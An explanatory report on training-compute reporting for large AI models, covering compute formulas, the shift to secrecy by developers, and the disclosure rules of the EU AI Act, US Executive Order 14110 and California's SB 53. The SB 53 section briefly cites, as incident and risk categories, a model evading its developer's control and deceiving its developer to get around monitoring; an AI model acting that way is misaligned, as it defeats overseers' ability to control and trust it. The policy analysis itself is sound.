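# Mandatory training-compute reporting and its use by regulators and rivals

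## What is training compute, and why did developers stop publishing it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Governments are interested in it because developers can plan and count it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The EU AI Act and a 2023 US executive order required developers of the largest models to report to government once training compute passed a set level. California's SB 53 uses the same quantity to determine which developers must publish safety documents. Until early 2023, the companies that built the leading language models commonly published their models' training compute, or enough information to work it out, but most of them now keep it secret.

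### What the number counts

A language model is a neural network: a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training runs data through the network and adjusts the parameters a little at a time. The work consists almost entirely of additions and multiplications, and one of these, on numbers with a fractional part, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total of such operations over the whole training process. They separate it from FLOP/s, operations per second, which is the speed of the hardware. Their example is Nvidia's A100 chip, with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. One A100 at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. (FLOP/s is like a car's speed, and training compute is like the distance driven.)

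Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, they run trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through the model and adjust it to get better at predicting the next token. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, write working code and refuse some requests. A growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes a great deal of computing but does not count towards training compute.

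Those definitions overlap in reinforcement learning, because a model has to run to produce the attempts that the grader scores. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, breaks down the $2.6 million cost of reinforcement learning for the larger model. Generating attempts accounted for 43.8%, updating the model for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%.

In 2024, it still made little difference whether a compute count included post-training. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it, and about 14% at the high end, excluding one small robotics model. Even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model built around reinforcement learning, that stage used only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). But leaving post-training out of the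 count is getting harder to defend, because developers have been scaling up reinforcement learning, and Heim and Koessler cited estimates that post-training can improve a model by the same amount as 5 to 20 times more training compute.

Published figures normally also leave out the failed runs and trial experiments that come before the final run. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, recommended reporting only the final run. It conceded that including the experiments would be more rigorous but more difficult.

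### Two ways to calculate it

The usual method counts operations from the size of the model and the amount of text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2 of these, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much computation, which adds another 4.

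Meta published both inputs for its largest Llama 3.1 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who knows the number of parameters and training tokens can therefore work out the compute, so a developer that wants to hide the compute must hide at least one of those two numbers.

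Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so the formula should count only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), which applies the formula to a range of open models, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion tokens. That comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give a figure some thirty times too high, about 4 × 10^25.

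The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. In one stage of pretraining, Meta ran 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips at about 400 trillion FLOP/s each, or 41% of peak. Together the chips ran at about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and at that rate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 67 days of continuous running. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates would still have to guess the utilisation, so the research group Epoch AI, whose database underlies Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

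### Why compute matters, and why it is not everything

Pretraining has a simple score called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text; lower is better. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form of such a scaling law:

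L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.054, in a version of the law without the floor. With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 12%, and halving the loss would take roughly 375,000 times the compute. Researchers have observed this law over a large range, but it is not a theorem, and the slope differs between experimental settings.

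A 12% cut in loss is small, but small cuts have tended to go along with visible gains in ability. This is because models learn the easy part of prediction early, such as spelling, grammar and common phrases. Most of the remaining improvement comes where the next word depends on a fact, a calculation or the thread of an argument. OpenAI used the regular relationship between compute and loss to make predictions about GPT-4 from small runs, which had between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss and also predicted the model's score on part of a programming test. It also says that some abilities remained hard to predict.

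A model's capability depends on data and algorithms as well as compute, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Better algorithms yield more capability from the same number of operations, which is called algorithmic efficiency. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found in one set of benchmark results that accuracy rose with compute and that newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount.

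The rate at which efficiency improves is much less certain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The rate is uncertain partly because the gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with its own experiments, which suggested that the gain for very small models might be only 20-fold. At the scale of 2023's large models, 72% of the gain it measured (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching from an older type of network to the Transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and quantity of text.

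On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some of them much less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the announcement. These models therefore used at most about 2.6 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, but are far more capable. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to algorithms. His statement doesn't cover every model, and one commenter in the thread pointed out that Anthropic's largest may well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

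A compute figure alone has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. But comparing it with the model's test results shows how efficiently the developer uses compute, which no benchmark measures.

### From publication to secrecy

Leading laboratories once disclosed enough for readers to compare the training compute of their competing models. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists parameters, tokens and training compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP) and DeepMind's Gopher (5.46 × 10^23) and Chinchilla (5.63 × 10^23), and parameters and training compute for Google's PaLM (2.5 × 10^24).

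*Please Report Your Compute* found that none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three major AI conferences in 2021 stated their compute unambiguously. It attributed this to missing norms and unreliable measuring tools rather than secrecy.

Secrecy about training compute began with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's technical report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" and gave no details of the model's architecture or size, its hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. These omissions cover nearly every term in both formulas. OpenAI did publish its scaling curves to show how well it could predict its own results, but it rescaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 was at 1. Readers could therefore see how results changed with relative compute, but not how much compute GPT-4 used.

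Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, an interview The Verge published the day after the launch. He expected that to change as models became able to do more harm. On competition, he said GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to build, and many other companies wanted to do the same. He also said OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research openly in the past.

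Sutskever's answer was about open-sourcing, and it doesn't apply well to a compute figure. Someone who wants to misuse a model can do a great deal with its parameters and something with a detailed recipe, but nothing with the number 3.8 × 10^25 alone. Any safety argument for hiding the number would have to be about competition, which is a different argument from Sutskever's but worth considering. Other developers might learn from the figure what it takes to catch up, and hurry to do so.

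Critics at the time mostly focused on omissions other than training compute. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people could not judge where the model would fail without knowing its training data. Jess Whittlestone, who headed AI policy at a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but objected to leaving such decisions to individual companies, and wanted independent third parties to have a larger role.

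Other developers also became less open. The newsletter Analytics Drift, summarising data from Stanford University, reported in 2026 that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped disclosing the size of their training data, which is one of the two inputs to the simpler formula. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much more than compute, fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The developers that remained open were mainly those that give their models away, such as Meta with Llama 3.1 and Xiaomi with MiMo.

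Developers became slightly less secretive in late 2026. OpenAI published the trend of its pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's trend in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that laboratories rarely share such data. McCandlish's statement about compute came the same day. He accepted that it would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the subject was too important to stay silent about. He gave an upper limit on the compute used for most of a year's models, but no figure for any individual model.

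### Telling a government and telling everyone

People who ask developers to report their compute may mean either confidential reporting or public disclosure. In confidential reporting, a developer gives the figure to an authority that must not publish it, whereas public disclosure makes it available to everyone, including rivals. Both differ from capability reporting, which covers what a model can do, including its results on tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI drew a similar line in the GPT-4 report. It withheld the details from the public but planned to share more of them with selected outsiders, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

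The case for reporting training compute to regulators does not by itself support publishing it, or vice versa. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and only the regulator needs the number for that. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, want it published. They argue that society cannot judge how fast AI will advance without knowing how much of its progress comes from compute, which is limited by chip factories and power supplies, and how much comes from know-how, which can spread and improve without them. They note that outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Reporting the figures confidentially to a government would not make those estimates more accurate.

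The objection that disclosure helps competitors also depends on who receives the figure. It applies directly to publication, but it applies to a confidential report only to the extent that the authority might leak the figure, lose it to hackers or pass it on. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, list required reporting of training compute among the tools available to governments, and leaks of strategic and commercial information among the risks.

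Whether the figures mainly help regulators or rivals depends on what a regulator can do with them when they indicate capability less reliably each year, and on how much they would add to what a competitor or a foreign state can already estimate.

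## What compute reporting did the EU AI Act and the 2023 US executive order create?

The EU AI Act requires companies to record how much compute they used to train a model, and to give the figure to the regulator in confidence when it asks. The 2023 US executive order led companies to report very large training runs confidentially to the Department of Commerce. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had made that reporting a regular duty. Neither scheme makes a model's training compute public. The closest public disclosure is a list of the most advanced models, which the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish.

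### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including companies established outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act calls such a company a "provider". The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these models through its AI Office.

The rules use two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines treats it as a rough test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission considers this amount typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. (By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, such a model would need about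 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B.)

Article 51 of the Act itself sets the higher threshold. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, is at almost four times the threshold. Providers of such models must also test for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers.

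The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. It is expected to do so as algorithms and hardware improve, and to add benchmarks of what models can do, according to a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the recital in *Chapter V*, its copy of the rules. In 2026 the Commission still gave the threshold as 10^25.

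### Two weeks to notify

Article 52 gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model meets the test for systemic risk, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition will usually apply first, because developers plan large training runs in advance. In its answers to companies' questions, the Commission expects providers to estimate the compute before a large pretraining run begins, since they have to set aside the hardware anyway.

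Meta trained Llama 3.1 before these duties applied, but at the speed of that run, training passes 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days. A developer planning such a run today would know before training began that it would pass the threshold, so the two-week notification period would already have started. The Commission should therefore learn about a model well before customers do.

The notification must include "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. A provider that relies on the compute test must show that the total is, or will be, above 10^25. Article 52 does not require the exact total, which does not exist before training. The Commission can therefore count on a notification only for a lower limit, though it may also include an estimate.

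A provider can use the same notification to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. One way is to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, so a notification can include information about capabilities as well as compute. Citing safeguards does not generally help, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that the model still has. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and end if it accepts. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of the model.

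The public can't work out the number of notifications by counting product launches. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, even if the provider sells later versions under new names. It acknowledges that people may need unpublished technical details from the provider to tell whether a release is legally a new model.

### What goes into the total

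The Commission lets providers choose how to calculate their compute. Its guidelines offer both the operation-counting method and the hardware method.

The EU's total is broader than the one Heim and Koessler recommended, which covered only pretraining. The Act refers to cumulative compute, and its recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training data produced by an algorithm, often another AI model. The compute used to train on synthetic data counts, and so does the compute used to generate it if the data is not publicly accessible. The compute used to train the model that generated the data does not count.

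Suppose a developer uses a model with 100 billion active parameters to write 5 trillion tokens of private training text. At about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, this adds:

2 × (1 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 1 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a tenth of the threshold, before any training on the text. If training the older model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, none of that compute counts toward the new model's total, although the new model benefits from it.

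As a rule of thumb, the guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cut-off is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The Commission evidently expected that some companies would have to build on models without knowing how much compute went into them.

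These guidelines set out how the Commission will apply the Act, but they do not bind the courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Where the compute figure is recorded

Under Article 53 and Annex XI, a model's technical documentation must include the computing resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. This duty applies to general-purpose models, for which the rough threshold is 10^23 FLOP, so it covers many more models than the duty to notify.

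Providers must keep this documentation up to date but only have to give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request, according to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines. National authorities can have the AI Office make the request for them. A provider that is never asked can therefore comply fully without disclosing its exact compute figure. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty if they meet certain conditions, unless the model has systemic risk.

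The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, includes a Model Documentation Form for this information. Signatories can use the form to show that they comply with Article 53, while other providers must show compliance in another adequate way. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of what they document, but doesn't require it.

The form has an entry for energy used in training and inference. Signatories that do not know how much energy training used must estimate it, unless they lack critical information about the computing or hardware. In that case, they record what information is missing, and the AI Office estimates the energy from the compute used.

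An energy figure can reveal training compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips rated at 700 watts each, or about 11.5 megawatts in total. Running continuously for 67 days, they would use roughly 18 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. Someone who knew the energy used and the type of chip could work backward to a fair estimate of the compute. Keeping the compute figure secret would therefore protect little if the energy figure were published, but the Act puts both in the same confidential documentation.

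Providers must give separate documentation to businesses that build products on their models, without waiting for a request. The Commission's summary of this documentation lists the model's architecture and parameters and the type and origin of its training data, but not its training compute or number of training tokens. These businesses may therefore learn something about the parameter count, but the Act does not entitle them to the token count, the other input to the compute formula.

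The public gets a summary of the content used for training, mainly for the benefit of copyright holders. The Commission's template requires the amount of data only in very broad ranges, so the summary does not give the token count needed for an accurate compute estimate.

### Who may pass the information on

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It specifically protects trade secrets and confidential business information, which would normally include an unpublished compute figure. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it.

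Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary, if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A foreign government could therefore lawfully receive a compute figure, but its regulator would have to keep it secret.

### The public list of models

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The paragraph does not require the list to give compute figures, but an entry would mean that the model had passed 10^25 FLOP or that the Commission had classified it on other grounds. For most models, readers would therefore learn a lower limit on training compute, but not whether the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP or fifty times as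 much.

It is doubtful whether this list exists. The Commission's Article 52 page, which has the Act's text as of late July 2026, sets out the duty to publish the list, but its related resources include only a link to the guidelines and none to a list. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by the German technology site heise that the Commission also declined in September 2026 to say which model versions were available in the EU. Neither fact proves that the list doesn't exist, since the Commission could have put it on another page, and available versions are not the same thing as models with systemic risk.

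### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU adopted amendments to the AI Act that did not change the compute-reporting duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Articles 51 to 55, Article 78 and Annex XI unchanged. It postpones many of the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028. Those rules concern what people use AI for, and the delay does not affect the duties of model providers.

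The package changed only one paragraph in the chapter on general-purpose models, Article 56(6). The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a type of binding EU measure, but it must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish the assessment. The Code's documentation form remains a voluntary way to comply.

The amendments also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. If the same company makes the model and the product, the AI Office can in most cases enter the company's premises in the EU, examine its records and order it to preserve documents. An inspection concerning a chatbot might therefore uncover training records for its model. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the Act's purposes, and must take account of confidentiality when it publishes decisions.

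On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce model providers' duties, most of which had applied for a year. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand information and documents, obtain access to models for testing, order providers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine. This gives the Commission a way to obtain a compute figure from an unwilling provider.

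The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. But it prefers to start with informal technical discussions, which it has held with providers since 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

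Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Because the Commission treats later versions from the same pretraining run as the same model, this grace period can also cover a product launched in 2026. The Commission may therefore have no right yet to the documentation of some models now in use.

### Executive Order 14110

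Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Department of Commerce to collect information about "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. It used compute to determine which companies had to report.

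The executive order's general threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Llama 3.1 405B used less than two-fifths of that. Going by McCandlish's statement, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 would also have fallen below it. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. This applied to clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second and had connections of at least 100 gigabits per second between machines. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed raising the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits per second (Federal Register, 2024).

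A cluster that just met the speed threshold could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed. At the 41% utilisation Meta reported, it would take about 28 days. The 16,384 chips Meta used for Llama 3.1 had about a sixth of the required speed, so meeting the threshold would have taken roughly 100,000 of them.

The US executive order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. This gave the US scheme a different purpose from the EU's. The Commerce Department wanted to know about dangerous capabilities and whether companies were protecting their models, but also whether the government should act "to stimulate development of dual-use foundation models". The same reports could therefore have helped the government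 restrain developers or encourage them to go faster.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security collected the first reports through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes the survey as a pilot for the regular reporting that Commerce proposed that September.

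### The proposed quarterly reports

The proposed rule would have required a company to email the bureau every quarter if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large enough cluster. The company would also have had to report plans to do either within six months of the report's due date. Regulators can learn about a single model sooner under the EU's two-week deadline, but the US proposal would have given the government quarterly updates on each large developer's plans.

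The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover:

- current and planned training, and the security measures protecting it
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they protected them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses
- other matters of safety, reliability or national security

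The list did not include the exact amount of training compute. The initial notification would have shown that a run was above 10^26, and the bureau could ask for more detail, but the text did not require it to ask for the total. Although compute determined who had to report, most of the required content was about security and capabilities. The only specific quantity of computing that the order required companies to report was the power of their clusters.

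The proposed rule also counted compute differently from the EU. It applied to any training run above 10^26 operations, while the AI Act adds up all the compute used to train a model. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the EU would count 1.2 × 10^26. The proposed rule defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", and did not make clear whether these stages would count as one run or two. If they were two, neither would have passed the threshold.

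The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that all or virtually all models in use were below 10^26. It planned a separate survey for biological models above the 10^23 threshold, which were not part of the quarterly scheme.

### Confidentiality and revocation

The US reports would have been about as secret as the EU's documentation. The Defense Production Act forbids officials from disclosing information from these surveys unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

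President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy of strengthening America's lead in AI. Commerce had taken comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024 but had not issued a final version, so the quarterly reports never became compulsory. The January 2024 survey had already taken place, and the revocation did not make the companies' answers public.

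Revoking the order did not change the Defense Production Act, so a future president could use the Act to demand similar reports without a new law from Congress.

### Who receives what

The table shows what each scheme required or proposed. "No" in the last column means the rules do not provide for publication, though companies can still publish their own figures.

| Information | Who receives it | When | Published? |
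|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** notice that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Within two weeks | No |
| **EU:** training compute and energy use | AI Office, and national authorities through it | On request | No |
| **EU:** model architecture and parameters | Businesses building on the model; AI Office on request | Provided to businesses without a request | No |
| **EU:** summary of training content | Everyone | Once the model is on the market | Yes, but without a compute figure |
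| **EU:** names of models with systemic risk | Everyone | The Commission must keep the list up to date | Required, but the Article 52 page links to no list |
| **US:** answers to the January 2024 survey | Commerce Department | 2024 | No |
| **US:** training runs above 10^26 operations, including plans for the next six months | Commerce Department | Quarterly, under the proposed rule | No; the rule never took effect |
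| **US:** security measures and red-teaming results | Commerce Department | Within 30 days of its questions, under the proposed rule | No; the rule never took effect |
| **US:** location and total computing power of large clusters | Commerce Department | On acquiring, developing or possessing one, under the order; quarterly under the proposed rule | No; the order is no longer in force |
| **US:** biological-sequence models above 10^23 operations | Commerce Department | In a planned separate survey | No |

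## What does California's SB 53 make developers disclose?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and summarise what their risk assessments found. It does not make them publish their training compute or report it to the state. The law uses compute only to determine which models and developers it covers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and its requirements took effect in January 2026.

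### The two tests

The first test is whether the model is a "frontier model", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore count together, which was uncertain under the rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Unlike the EU's rules, SB 53 doesn't mention the compute used to generate synthetic data.

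A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use enough compute for it to qualify. A company can therefore be a frontier developer before its model is finished. Adapting someone else's model is probably not enough, because the definition counts the computing power the person "has used, or intends to use". A company that spent 10^24 FLOP fine-tuning a model that another company had trained with 2 × 10^26 would probably not be a frontier developer.

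Under the second test, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a big technology company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But a start-up with billions from investors and little revenue would not count as large, however much compute it used.

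| Duty | Which frontier developers? | Who sees the information? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with basic facts about a new model | All | Everyone |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, in the same report | Large only | Everyone |
| Safety framework | Large only | Everyone |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All | Office of Emergency Services |
| Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | Large only | Office of Emergency Services |

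The law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for model providers is at least €15 million.

### What developers must publish

The main public document is the safety framework, in which a large developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's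 control.

The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities pose such a risk, and what it does if they do. It must also cover how the developer protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

The state does not set the standards in these frameworks, and a committee of the California State Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach". But the law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. This gives the public something to hold the company to, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little or word its promises loosely.

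A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller frontier developer's report must include its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A rival could find most of this by opening the product. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the document about a model's testing and safety that developers often publish at launch.

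These duties apply only when the developer makes the model available to others, which does not include giving it to outsiders mainly for development or testing. A company can therefore use its most capable model internally for months without publishing a report on it.

### What goes only to the state

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

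SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, or loss of control of a model, counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The only kind of incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

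The model must also have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If a model below that threshold caused deaths, the law would encourage but not require its developer to report the incident.

A large developer must also send the Office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The phrase "any assessment" does not itself set a minimum for what the developer must assess. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warned that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no required minimum, companies have a reason to assess less thoroughly or not at all. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring the developer's framework to describe how it assesses risks from internal use, but the developer writes that framework itself.

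SB 53 exempts both kinds of report, as well as whistleblower reports, from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets anyone request state documents. The legislature said the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not cite trade secrets as a reason, although they matter elsewhere in the law.

The Office and the attorney general may share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The provision that allows this sharing does not mention the summaries about internal use. Arnold and Llerena found it "confusing" that some state laws restrict the sharing of such information, since unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant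 to national security.

From 2027, the Office must also produce an annual report of combined, anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets.

### Redactions

A developer may redact its published documents without anyone's approval if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In a California State Senate press release, the bill author's office said companies would disclose their documents "in redacted form to protect intellectual property", but the final law permits redaction without requiring it.

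The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the removal. Readers might learn, for example, that a developer removed details of a hacking test for security reasons, but not what the details were. The developer must keep the full version for five years. The law does not give the Office a routine right to see it, though the attorney general might seek it in a lawsuit.

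### No compute figure, even for the state

None of these disclosures has to include a compute figure. In the law's full text, reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), training compute appears only in the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The frameworks and reports also don't have to include the number of parameters or training tokens, the chips, the length of training or the energy used. Outsiders therefore don't get the inputs to either of the usual formulas for training compute.

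A developer that mentioned its compute in a published document could redact the figure as a trade secret, but leaving the figure out is easier because it requires no explanation.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's two-week notification duty. Each company works out for itself whether its training compute is above 10^26 FLOP, and does not have to show anyone the calculation. If a company wrongly decides that it is below the threshold, the state might not find out.

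An employee who knew the true compute total could tell California's attorney general that their company had passed 10^26 FLOP and published nothing. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they make such a report with reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law, and the report is confidential.

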